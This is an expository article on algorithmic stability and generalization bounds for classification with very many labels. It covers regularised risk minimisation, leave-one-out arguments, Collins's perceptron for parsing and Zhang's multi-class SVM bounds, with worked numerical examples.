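# Algorithmic stability and generalization bounds that do not depend on the number of labels

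## The generalization gap and the size of the label set

A machine-learning method is algorithmically stable if swapping one of its training examples for another barely changes the predictions of the model it produces. Researchers use stability to bound how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Many other bounds of this kind get weaker as the number of possible answers grows, but a bound based on stability does not have to depend on that number. The number can be enormous in a task like translation, where a program picks one sentence out of all the sentences it could write.

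In supervised learning, an algorithm takes n examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and returns a predictor. A predictor is a rule that assigns a label to every input, including those not among the examples. The standard assumption is that the n examples and all later ones are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. The theory therefore does not cover a model trained on newspaper prose and then applied to legal contracts.

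A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, and the simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The population risk R(h) of a predictor h is its expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical risk R_S(h) is its average loss on the training data S. The population risk is what matters to a user, but we can compute only the empirical risk because the data distribution is unknown.

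The generalization gap is the population risk of the learned predictor minus its empirical risk. The excess risk is the population risk of the learned predictor minus that of the best predictor in a comparison set. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of its training examples and 8% of new ones, while the best predictor in the comparison set errs on 6% of new ones. The generalization gap is 3 percentage points and the excess risk is 2. A small gap does not by itself make a predictor useful, since an algorithm that returns the same rule whatever the data has an average gap of exactly zero. A guarantee about excess risk therefore also requires the algorithm to fit the training data reasonably well.

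### Ten labels, a hundred thousand, and 10^90

Let K be the size of the label set, the set of possible outputs. For handwritten digits, K is 10. The long-standing MNIST digit benchmark, described in Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), has 60,000 training images, or about 6,000 per label.

A language model picks the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from a fixed vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Llama 2, 100,278 for OLMo and 200,019 for GPT-4o, so K = 100,000 labels is an ordinary size. With a million training examples, each label has ten on average, but many will have none because some words are far more common than others.

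If the output is a sentence of 30 words over a vocabulary of 1,000, the label set has 1,000^30 = 10^90 elements. A million training examples contain at most a million labels, so the algorithm will have seen almost none of the sentences it may later have to produce. Seldin illustrates this kind of task, called structured prediction, with translation from English to Danish in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Tong Zhang argued in *Class-size Independent Generalization Analsis of Some Discriminative Multi-Category Classification Methods* (2004) that for parsing, translation and web search the label set may as well be treated as infinite, and that a useful bound should therefore be label-free, meaning that it does not contain the size of the label set.

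### Scores and feature maps

The same setup covers all three cases. A feature map Ψ turns an input x and a candidate label y into a vector Ψ(x,y). The predictor has a weight vector w of the same length, scores each label by the dot product w·Ψ(x,y), and outputs the label with the highest score.

Ordinary multi-class classification, with one weight vector per class, is a special case. Liu and Li (2026), in *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors*, write it with a block feature map Ψ(x,c), a vector with one block per class that has x in block c and zeros elsewhere. With three classes and x = (0.6, 0.8), Ψ(x,2) is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If w is the class vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ stacked into one vector, then w·Ψ(x,2) equals w₂·x. The last layer of a language model has this form too. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head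 Quantization*, describe it as a matrix with one row of weights per token, which multiplies the vector that the earlier layers compute. The match is exact only if those earlier layers stay fixed, since a full language model also learns its features.

No computer can store a separate weight vector for each of 10^90 sentences, so the labels have to share weights. One simple choice is a feature for every ordered pair of words, counting how often the second word directly follows the first in the candidate sentence. A real translator would also need features of the input. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives a million word-pair features, and the same million weights score every possible sentence.

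The norm of a vector is its length, so (3, 4) has norm √(9+16) = 5. Let κ be the largest norm any feature vector can have. The block map surrounds x with blocks of zeros, which do not change its norm, so κ does not grow with K. The absolute value of a score is at most κ times the norm of w. If w has norm 10 and κ = 1, every score lies between −10 and 10.

### Margin loss and cross-entropy

Counting errors gives a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, which is awkward to minimise. Algorithms minimise a smoother stand-in. The margin loss fixes a margin ρ and, for each wrong label y', takes the task loss of answering y' instead of y, minus the lead of the right label divided by ρ. The loss is the largest of these values, or zero if they are all negative:

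max over y' ≠ y of [ task loss(y',y) − (w·Ψ(x,y) − w·Ψ(x,y'))/ρ ], floored at 0.

Suppose ρ = 1, the task loss is 1 for any wrong digit, and an image of a 3 scores 2.0 as a "3", 1.2 as an "8" and −1.0 as a "1". The "8" contributes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the "1" contributes 1 − 3 = −2. The margin loss is the largest contribution, 0.2, even though the prediction is correct, because the lead over "8" is smaller than the margin. If a wrong label wins, the correct label's lead over it is zero or negative, so the margin loss is at least the task loss. A bound on the margin loss therefore also bounds the task loss. For sentences, the task loss can be the share of wrong words, and a candidate with three wrong words out of thirty then has to trail the correct sentence by only a tenth of the margin to contribute no loss.

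Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, converts scores into probabilities. A label's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all labels, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right label's probability. With only the three digits above, the "3" gets probability 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. Cross-entropy depends on the score of every label, whereas the margin loss compares the right label only with its worst competitor. When all K labels have equal scores, cross-entropy is ln K, about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens, while the margin loss with task loss 1 is 1 for any K.

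Both losses are convex in w. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. For example, with a single weight w, max(0, 1 − w) is 1 at w = 0 and 0 at w = 4. Halfway between them it is 0, below the average of 0.5. The margin loss is a maximum of functions that are each linear in w plus a constant, and any such maximum is convex. *Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (Mustafa, Lei and colleagues, 2021) also caps the loss at the largest possible task loss, which breaks convexity. If the example is capped at 1, it is 1 at w = −2 and 0 at w = 1, but still 1 halfway between them, above the average of 0.5. Stability proofs for these methods rely on convexity, so the uncapped loss is the relevant one.

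The last quantity needed is the Lipschitz constant G, the largest rate at which the loss can change as the weights move. If w moves by a distance of 0.01, no score changes by more than 0.01κ, so no difference between two scores changes by more than 0.02κ. Dividing by ρ gives a change of at most 0.02κ/ρ in each wrong label's term. The maximum of several terms cannot change by more than the term that changes most, so G = 2κ/ρ regardless of the number of labels. Mustafa and colleagues prove the general fact behind this, that the margin loss changes by at most 2/ρ times the largest change in any single score, a property called ℓ∞-Lipschitz continuity. Cross-entropy also has a bound that does not depend on the number of labels. Its gradient is a weighted average of all the feature vectors minus the right label's feature vector, so its norm is at most 2κ.

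One set of values makes it possible to compare bounds:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | training examples | 1,000,000 |
| K | labels | 100,000 |
| κ | largest norm of a feature vector | 1 |
| ρ | margin | 1 |
| B | norm of the reference predictor | 10 |
| G | Lipschitz constant, 2κ/ρ | 2 |

### The cost of covering every predictor

If we fix a predictor before seeing the data, the gap is easy to bound. The training losses are then independent draws whose mean is the population risk, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can fall below that mean. For n examples and losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With a million examples and a 1% chance of failure, t is about 0.0015.

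The argument fails for a learned predictor because the predictor depends on the data. Seldin gives an example with 2n students, where the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The class of candidate predictors contains every mapping from IDs to "even" or "odd". After n random students, some mapping in the class fits the data perfectly, but at least half the students are unseen, and its predictions for them are no better than guesses. Its training error is 0, and its expected error is at least 1/4.

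The classical repair is to demand a guarantee for every predictor in the class at once, which then covers whichever one the algorithm returns. This is uniform convergence. For a finite class of M predictors it follows from the union bound: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each predictor misleads with probability at most exp(−2nt²), so the chance that any of them does is at most M·exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for t:

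t = √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the logarithm of the size M of a predictor class as the length of the description needed to identify the predictor the algorithm selected. More labels usually mean more predictors, and so a longer description. In both examples below, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 1%. The first class contains every rule that assigns one of K labels to each of 10,000 possible inputs, so M = K^10,000. The second contains linear predictors with one weight vector per label, 100 features, and 16 bits per weight, so M = 2^(1,600K).

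| K | Gap bound, all rules on 10,000 inputs | Gap bound, one weight vector per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 7.4 |
| 10^90 | 1.02 | about 2 × 10^43 |

An error rate never exceeds 1, so any entry above 1 provides no guarantee. The quantity under the square root grows logarithmically with K in the first class and linearly in the second.

The growth in the second class is real, even though counting bits is a crude measure that treats two nearly identical predictors as separate risks. The Natarajan dimension, which measures the capacity of a multi-class family, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which one can name two candidate labels per input and then find, for every way of choosing between the candidates, a predictor in the class that makes exactly those choices. Liu and Li proved that for linear predictors with one distinct weight vector per class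 it equals d(K−1) − 1, where d is the number of features and both d and K are at least 3. With d = 100 and K = 100,000 that is 9,999,899, about ten times the number of training examples. Suppose a coin flip fixes the label of each of those inputs in advance, and examples are drawn uniformly from them. Some predictor in the class is perfect, but a million examples reveal at most about a tenth of the labels, so any algorithm will err on average at least 45% of the time.

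No algorithm avoids that example, so a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of labels, K, needs some restriction, usually on the norm of the weights. Weights of norm 10 cannot separate ten million coin flips with a margin of 1 when the features have norm at most 1, so comparing the algorithm only with reference predictors of norm B excludes such cases. Sharing weights among labels is not enough. With a million word-pair weights at 16 bits each, the count no longer depends on K, but the bound is still 2.4. Even with a limit on the norm, guarantees that hold for every predictor tend to depend on K. Mustafa and colleagues' uniform bound for norm-limited predictors contains the logarithm of K, and they left open whether the logarithm is necessary or an artefact of their proof.

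Uniform convergence covers many predictors that a given algorithm would never return. Regularised risk minimisation returns only one predictor for each dataset, with weights w that minimise the empirical risk plus (λ/2) times the squared norm of w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A guarantee for that one algorithm might not need to depend on K. An early result suggested that the choice of algorithm matters more with many labels than with two. As *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) recounts, Natarajan already knew of multi-class problems that some algorithm can learn although uniform convergence fails. A label-free bound for regularised risk minimisation could depend only on n, G and B. The natural combination is GB/√n, which for the values above is 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02.

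## Stability as a reason to generalize, 1978 to 2002

Stability arguments began with nearest-neighbour rules. A k-nearest-neighbour rule stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored inputs closest to it. Counting predictors does not help bound the rule's error on new data because, as Kearns and Ron (1997) point out in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, the rule can return arbitrarily complex predictors, and no fixed class of limited capacity contains them all. The training error does not help either. With k = 1, every training input is its own nearest neighbour, so unless two examples share an input, the training error is zero however often the rule errs on new data.

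### Leaving one example out

Statisticians in the 1970s turned to the leave-one-out estimate, which is the share of failures when each of the n examples in turn is used to test a predictor trained on the other n − 1. Each test uses an example that played no part in training, so the expected value of the estimate is the expected risk of the algorithm trained on n − 1 examples. But any two of the training sets have n − 2 examples in common, so the tests are not independent, and in principle they could all go wrong together.

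Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, showed that the leave-one-out error estimate is reliable for k-local rules, whose answer depends only on the new input and its k nearest training examples. For any distribution of the data, the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true error is at most a constant divided by n. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, quote the bound as (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². For k = 1 and n = 1,000,000, its square root is 0.0025, so the estimate is typically within a quarter of a percentage point of the true error. Rogers and Wagner write in their abstract that the constant may depend on the number of labels, among other quantities, but this formula contains only k and n.

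The bound holds because one example has little influence on a local rule. Removing it can change the answer at a new input only if it was one of the k nearest, which has probability k/n. A lemma in Devroye and Wagner (1979), *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, extends the argument to every rule that ignores the order of its examples. It bounds the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate by 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that removing one example changes the answer at a new input. For a k-local rule, this is (0.5 + 3k)/n. With two labels and a majority vote among the k neighbours, Devroye and Wagner replaced k/n by (4/n)√(k/2π), since one neighbour rarely decides the vote. At k = 100, that is about 16/n instead of 100/n.

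The lemma's bound is weak when the rule is unstable. Devroye and Wagner describe an example in which a fair coin determines each label and the rule always predicts the majority label of the whole training set. Its true error is 50%. If exactly half of the training labels are heads, leaving out a head gives tails the majority, and leaving out a tail gives heads the majority. The rule therefore gets every left-out label wrong, and the leave-one-out estimate is 100%. With a million examples, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.0008, which is too high to allow an error of order 1/n.

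The number of labels also enters the same paper through its main theorem, which concerns rules that add up the weights of the training examples carrying each label, with nearby examples weighing more. The proof bounds the probability that one example changes the winning label by comparing one label with each of its K − 1 rivals and adding up the probabilities that a comparison flips. The result grows like (K − 1)/√n. For K = 100,000 and n = 1,000,000 that ratio is about 100, which is useless as a bound because the quantity being bounded, a squared difference between error rates, is at most 1. A stability proof can therefore still introduce a factor of K if it measures stability one pair of labels at a time.

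### Where to measure the change

A bound on the generalization gap concerns the training error, not the leave-one-out estimate, and for this purpose it matters a great deal at which point we measure the effect of a changed example. Let z stand for an input together with its label, A(S) for the predictor that algorithm A returns on the training set S, and ℓ(A(S), z) for its loss at z. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, distinguished several versions of stability, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, later worked with an on-average version based on replacement. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, with a loss of 1 per error, separates them:

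| Version | Change to the data | Where the loss is measured | Value for one nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | remove one example | at an unrelated fresh point, on average | at most 1/n |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | remove one example | at the removed example, on average | true error with n − 1 examples |
| On-average replace-one stability | replace one example by a fresh one | at the fresh one, on average | true error |
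| Uniform stability | replace one example | at the worst point, for the worst dataset | 1 |

Kearns and Ron coined the name hypothesis stability for the property that Devroye and Wagner had used. This property is enough to make the leave-one-out estimate accurate, but it does not guarantee the accuracy of the training error, which is zero for the one-nearest-neighbor rule.

Uniform stability is the most demanding version. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every point z,

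|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε.

Bousquet and Elisseeff defined stability in terms of removing an example. If removing an example changes no loss by more than β, replacing one changes no loss by more than 2β, because the losses after training on S and on S′ are each within β of the losses after training on the examples they share. Recent work, such as Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), *Algorithmic Stability I*, uses replacement directly.

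This definition takes the worst case over datasets as well as points, so the majority rule has ε = 1 even though a near-tie is improbable. More generally, Bousquet and Elisseeff observed that with a loss of 0 or 1, ε can only be 0 or 1, and is 0 only for an algorithm that always returns the same classifier. Losses that vary gradually avoid the problem. Suppose the coin predictor reports the share of heads among the training labels, and its loss is the distance between that share and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Replacing one example then changes the loss by at most 1/n.

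### The swap argument

A five-line argument links uniform stability to the generalization gap. Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training set, let z₁′, …, zₙ′ be n further independent draws from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′. E denotes the average over all these draws.

1. By definition, the expected empirical risk is E R_S(A(S)) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ).
2. For each i, E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′). Both sides are the expected loss at an example that belongs to the training set. The examples zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging them leaves the average unchanged.
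3. For each i, E R(A(S)) = E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′), because zᵢ′ is a fresh example that had no influence on A(S).
4. Subtracting gives E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].
5. S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ differ in one example, so every term in the sum lies between −ε and ε, and so does the average.

An ε-uniformly stable algorithm therefore has an expected generalization gap of at most ε. Steps 2 and 3 need the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, and the expectations have to be finite. The proof does not depend on the size or capacity of the set of predictors that the algorithm chooses from. The number of labels, K, can affect the result only through the value of ε. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) gives the same argument for randomized algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, by averaging over the algorithm's random choices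 in the definition of ε.

Step 4 is an equality, so the expected gap is exactly the on-average replace-one change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to show that on-average stability and a small expected gap are the same property. Uniform stability is sufficient for a small expected gap but not necessary. In practice, people prove uniform stability because they can check it without knowing the distribution.

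The equality also shows what goes wrong with memorisation. For the one-nearest-neighbour rule, the loss at zᵢ′ is an ordinary test loss before zᵢ′ joins the training set and zero afterwards, so the replace-one change is the entire true error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a more extreme case. The examples are random real numbers between 0 and 1, a predictor is any finite list of numbers, and the loss is 1 for a number that is not on the list. An algorithm that minimises the training error can return the training set as its list. Its training error is then 0, but its risk is 1 for any sample size, because a fresh number is almost surely not on a finite list. Every other list also has risk 1, so the excess risk is 0 even though the training error is completely misleading.

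### Why a penalty on the norm gives stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main examples of stable algorithms are forms of regularised risk minimisation. Write its objective as

F_S(w) = R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

and take the loss to be convex and G-Lipschitz in w.

A convex Lipschitz loss does not guarantee stability without the penalty. Suppose that each example is either 0 or 10, and the algorithm picks the w with the smallest average distance |w − z| to the examples. This loss is convex with G = 1, and the minimiser is whichever number is more common. With 1,000,001 examples, 500,001 of them zeros, w is 0. Changing a single zero to a ten moves w to 10, because the average distance varies so little between 0 and 10 that one example can decide the minimiser. With the penalty added and λ = 0.0004, the average distance after the change falls at a rate of only 1/n as w grows, while the penalty rises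 at a rate of λw. The two balance at w = 1/(λn), so the same replacement moves w by about 0.0025 instead of 10.

The general proof rests on how fast F_S must rise away from its minimum. For any vectors w and v, and any t between 0 and 1,

‖(1−t)w + tv‖² = (1−t)‖w‖² + t‖v‖² − t(1−t)‖w − v‖².

Since R_S is convex, it follows that

F_S((1−t)w + tv) ≤ (1−t)F_S(w) + tF_S(v) − (λ/2)t(1−t)‖w − v‖².

If w is the minimiser, the left side is at least F_S(w). Subtract (1−t)F_S(w) from both sides, divide by t and let t shrink to zero. What remains is

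F_S(v) ≥ F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖² for every v.

This property is strong convexity, used here at the minimiser. Now let S′ be S with one example z replaced by z′, and let w and w′ be the minimisers for S and S′. Apply the inequality once at each minimiser:

F_S(w′) ≥ F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w′‖²

F_S′(w) ≥ F_S′(w′) + (λ/2)‖w − w′‖²

Add the two and rearrange:

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ [F_S(w′) − F_S′(w′)] + [F_S′(w) − F_S(w)].

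Inside each bracket the penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 shared examples. Only z and z′ are left, each with weight 1/n:

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(w′, z) − ℓ(w, z)] + (1/n)[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)].

By the Lipschitz condition each bracket is at most G‖w − w′‖, so the right side is at most (2G/n)‖w − w′‖. Dividing by λ‖w − w′‖ gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2G/(λn).

A weight change of this size alters the loss at any point by at most G times as much, so regularised risk minimisation is uniformly stable with

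ε = 2G²/(λn).

G appears squared because the proof uses the Lipschitz condition twice, once to limit how far one example can move the weights and once to turn that movement into a change in loss. Neither the length of the weight vector nor K appears. For the margin loss, G is 2κ/ρ for any number of labels, so ε is 8κ²/(ρ²λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved their theorem for predictors that output a single real number, which covers regression and two-label classification. They penalise λ‖w‖² instead of (λ/2)‖w‖², and they remove an example instead of replacing it. After adjusting for these differences, their constant agrees with the one above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use strong convexity at only one of the two minimisers, so their bound, 4G²/(λn), is twice as large.

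Convexity is the hardest assumption to drop. Kearns and Ron describe an algorithm that minimises training error when two very different predictors have almost the same risk. As examples accumulate, the algorithm may have to switch from one predictor to the other, which changes its predictions a lot but its risk hardly at all. For such cases they proposed error stability, a weaker notion that tracks only the change in risk. A small penalty on the norm does not rule out such switches if the loss has several separate minima.

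The proof also assumes exact minimisation. If training stops when the objective is within γ of its minimum, strong convexity only guarantees that the weights are within √(2γ/λ) of the minimiser, and ε can grow by 2G√(2γ/λ). With G = 2 and λ = 0.0004, keeping that increase below 0.01 requires γ below about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, and few people train to that accuracy.

### What the penalty costs

A huge λ makes ε tiny but holds the weights near zero, and the excess risk includes this cost. Let u be any reference predictor of norm at most B, chosen without looking at the data. Since the algorithm minimises F_S,

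R_S(w) ≤ F_S(w) ≤ F_S(u) ≤ R_S(u) + (λ/2)B².

The expected empirical risk of u is its population risk R(u), because u does not depend on the sample. The swap argument adds at most ε in passing from R_S(w) to R(w). So

E R(w) − R(u) ≤ 2G²/(λn) + (λ/2)B².

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 2G/(B√n), and there each is GB/√n. The expected excess risk is then at most

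2GB/√n.

With G = 2, B = 10 and a million examples, the best λ is 0.0004 and the bound is 0.04:

| λ | Largest weight change | ε | Cost of the penalty, (λ/2)B² | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.202 |
| 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.202 |

A predictor with all weights zero has margin loss 1 when every wrong label has task loss 1, so a guarantee of 0.04 is meaningful. The guarantee is the same for ten labels as for 100,000, and it holds on average over training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a version that holds with high probability, but with a weaker rate.

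Choosing λ this way requires a guess at B. If the good reference predictor has norm 20 instead of 10, λ = 0.0004 gives 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, a mild increase over the 0.08 from the best choice of λ. A more serious limitation is that the bound is relative to u. If no predictor of norm 10 has a low margin loss on the task, coming within 0.04 of the best one is of little use.

Bousquet and Elisseeff remarked that a stable algorithm has to depart significantly from minimising the training error, and memorisation illustrates this. Suppose every pair of input and label has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere, and no input ever occurs twice. Nothing learned about one input then carries over to another. With λ = 0.0004 and a million examples, raising the weight of a correct pair lowers the average loss at rate 1/n and raises the penalty at rate λ times the weight, so the weight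 stops at 1/(λn) = 0.0025. On each training example the right label scores about 0.0025 above the others, so the margin loss is about 0.9975. On a new input all scores are zero and the margin loss is 1, so the gap is 0.0025, well below ε = 0.02. Yet the predictor is right on every training example and almost always wrong on new ones, because with 100,000 labels all tied at zero it can only guess. The theorem still holds, since it bounds the margin loss on new data, and the margin loss on the training data was already close to 1.

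## The first bounds free of the number of classes, 2001 to 2004

The stability theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff did not cover classification with many labels. Computational linguists needed that case most. A parser assigns a sentence a parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases, and each possible tree is a label. A sentence of 20 words has 1.8 billion binary-branching trees. If each of a tree's 19 branching points can carry one of ten labels, such as "noun phrase", the count is about 10^28.

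In *Parameter Estimation for Statistical Parsing Models* (2001), Collins applied linear scores to this problem. A grammar supplies the candidate trees for a sentence x, and the feature vector Ψ(x,y) counts how often each grammar rule occurs in tree y. The usual way to set the weights was maximum likelihood, which derives them from the relative frequencies of the rules in the training trees. Collins constructed a process that generates only three trees, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. However large the training set, a grammar fitted to this process by maximum likelihood misparses two of the three sentences, which make up 30% of new data, while other weights on the same rules make no errors.

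That was a reason to train on the parser's mistakes directly, and a guarantee for such training had to account for the number of candidates. Zhang described the problem in general terms, with a routine that maps each input x to a set of candidates, GEN(x). In web search, GEN(x) can be every page that contains at least one of the query words. GEN(x) is smaller than the full label set but can still be enormous, so Zhang wanted bounds that do not depend on its size either. In this section, K is the size of GEN(x). The theory assumes that a program can find the highest-scoring candidate. For a context-free grammar, a program can do this in polynomial time without listing the trees.

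### Counting the perceptron's mistakes

Collins proposed a variant of the 1958 perceptron algorithm. The variant starts with weights w = 0. For each example in turn, it finds the highest-scoring candidate z. If z is the right label y, w stays the same. Otherwise the algorithm adds Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(x,z) to w, which raises the score of y relative to z.

Let M be the feature diameter, the greatest distance between the feature vectors of two candidates for the same input. It is at most 2κ. Suppose that some weight vector w* of norm B separates the data with margin 1, meaning that on every example the right label leads every other candidate by at least 1. Then the perceptron makes at most M²B² mistakes, however many times it goes through the data. Collins (2002), in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, adapted the proof from the two-label case:

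1. At each mistake, w·w* grows by at least 1, because w*·(Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(x,z)) is at least 1. After k mistakes w·w* ≥ k, and therefore ‖w‖ ≥ k/B.
2. At each mistake, ‖w‖² grows by at most M². The growth is ‖Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(x,z)‖², which is at most M², plus twice w·(Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(x,z)), which is zero or negative because z had the highest score. After k mistakes ‖w‖² ≤ kM².
3. Together these give k²/B² ≤ kM², so k ≤ M²B².

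With κ = 1 and B = 10, M is at most 2 and the limit is 400 mistakes, whether there are ten candidates or 10^28. Only one wrong candidate enters each update, so the number of others does not affect the limit.

A leave-one-out argument turns this into a bound on the expected error on new data. If the perceptron runs over n + 1 examples until it makes no more mistakes, leaving out an example that never caused an update produces the same final weights, and those weights classify that example correctly. At most M²B² of the n + 1 leave-one-out tests can therefore fail. The expected error after training on n examples is thus at most M²B²/(n + 1), which is 0.0004 for a million examples.

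Real data is rarely separable. For non-separable data, Collins used a result of Freund and Schapire about the voted perceptron, which goes through the data once, keeps every intermediate weight vector and predicts by a vote among them. Let D² be the sum, over the examples, of the squared amount by which the right label's lead under w* falls short of 1. The expected error, averaged over the draw of the data, is at most 2(MB + D)²/(n + 1). If the right label only ties with its best rival on 1% of a million examples and leads by at least 1 on the rest, D is 100 and the bound is 2 × 120²/1,000,001, or about 2.9%. On part-of-speech tagging of *Wall Street Journal* text, a variant that averages the weight vectors had an error rate of 2.89%, against 3.28% for a maximum-entropy tagger. This experiment shows that the algorithm is practical but does not test the bound.

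Removing the number of candidates from a guarantee that covers every weight vector at once was harder. Collins proved a margin bound of this kind in a 2004 book chapter that revised the parsing paper, but the bound contains the logarithm of the largest number of candidates. For parse trees, that logarithm grows in proportion to the length of the sentence. Collins called it an open problem whether a tighter bound could avoid the logarithm, and took the perceptron as a sign that one might exist. The chapter also gives a guarantee for the perceptron that holds with high probability and does not depend on the number of candidates. The proof uses the fact that the final weights depend only on the examples that caused updates. If the perceptron makes 400 updates on a million examples, its error is at most about 0.35% with probability 99%.

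### Removing one example from a regularised method

Zhang proved bounds of the same kind for regularised risk minimisation, starting from a lemma about removing one example. Take n + 1 examples with convex losses L₁, …, Lₙ₊₁. Let w minimise the sum of all these losses plus (λn/2)‖w‖², and let w₍ₖ₎ minimise the same objective without Lₖ. Dividing an objective by n does not move its minimum, so w₍ₖ₎ is exactly what regularised risk minimisation returns when it trains on the n other examples. The lemma states that

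‖w₍ₖ₎ − w‖ ≤ ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖/(λn).

The gradient of each objective is zero at its own minimiser, so λn·w = −Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(w), and λn·w₍ₖ₎ is the same sum at w₍ₖ₎ without the term for k. Subtract the first equation from the second and take the dot product with w₍ₖ₎ − w:

λn‖w₍ₖ₎ − w‖² = ∇Lₖ(w)·(w₍ₖ₎ − w) − Σ_{i≠k} (∇Lᵢ(w₍ₖ₎) − ∇Lᵢ(w))·(w₍ₖ₎ − w).

Every term of the last sum is nonnegative, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line. After we drop the sum, the right side is at most ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖·‖w₍ₖ₎ − w‖, and dividing by λn‖w₍ₖ₎ − w‖ gives the lemma. For a loss with kinks, a subgradient (the slope of a plane that touches the function from below) replaces the gradient.

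The general proof for regularised risk minimisation used G, the steepest slope the loss has anywhere. Zhang's lemma uses only the slope on example k at the trained weights. If example k lies strictly beyond the margin of a hinge-type loss, the loss and its slope are both zero, and removing the example does not change the trained weights. The same is true of a perceptron example that never caused an update.

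### A support vector machine with K − 1 penalties per example

Zhang first applied the lemma to a multi-category support vector machine that Weston and Watkins had proposed in 1998. Its loss on an example is a sum of hinges, one for each wrong label c: the sum of max(0, 1 − lead over c). The gradient of this loss can have norm (K − 1)M, so the general stability bound 2G²/(λn) would contain the square of K − 1. Zhang avoided this by counting how many margins the trained weights w actually violate:

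1. Let vₖ be the number of wrong labels on example k over which the lead is below 1. Each contributes a vector of norm at most M to the gradient, so by the lemma removing example k moves the weights by at most Mvₖ/(λn). No lead on that example then falls by more than M²vₖ/(λn).
2. At a violated margin the hinge is 1 minus the lead, so the hinge and the lead add up to 1. Summed over all violated margins, this means that the total of the vₖ equals the total hinge loss H plus the total of the leads.
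3. Taking the dot product of w with the zero-gradient condition shows that those leads add up to λn‖w‖². The total of the vₖ is therefore H + λn‖w‖².
4. Count only the largest hinge on each left-out example. The leave-one-out total is then at most H + (M²/(λn))(H + λn‖w‖²).

Since w minimises H + (λn/2)‖w‖², any reference predictor u can replace it on the right side once the terms are grouped. For every u, the expected error is at most

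[(max(λn, M²) + M²)/(λn)] × [expected sum of hinges of u + λn‖u‖²/(2(n + 1))].

K does not appear in the formula. Now suppose that a separator w* of norm B has a lead of at least 1 over every wrong candidate on every input that can occur. All its hinges are zero. As λ shrinks towards zero, the first factor becomes 2M²/(λn) and the second is λnB²/(2(n + 1)), so λ cancels and the expected error is at most

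M²B²/(n + 1).

This is the same bound as for the perceptron, and Zhang noted that it matches Collins's result. As far as Zhang knew, no one had previously shown that a large-margin method trained on all the data at once could generalise independently of the number of classes. With the running values the bound is again 0.0004, a hundred times smaller than the 0.04 from the general stability proof, because it falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. However, it holds only if a separator exists, which is a much stronger condition on the data and fails if even one input can occur with two different labels.

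### One mistake counted many times

When no separator exists, the bound can still depend on the number of labels through the expected sum of hinges. Suppose that for 1% of inputs all the candidates have the zero vector as their features. Every score is then zero whatever the weights, and every hinge is 1. With K = 100,000, the loss on such an input is 99,999, so the right side of the theorem is at least about 1,000 for every reference predictor. This is useless as a bound on an error rate, which is at most 1.

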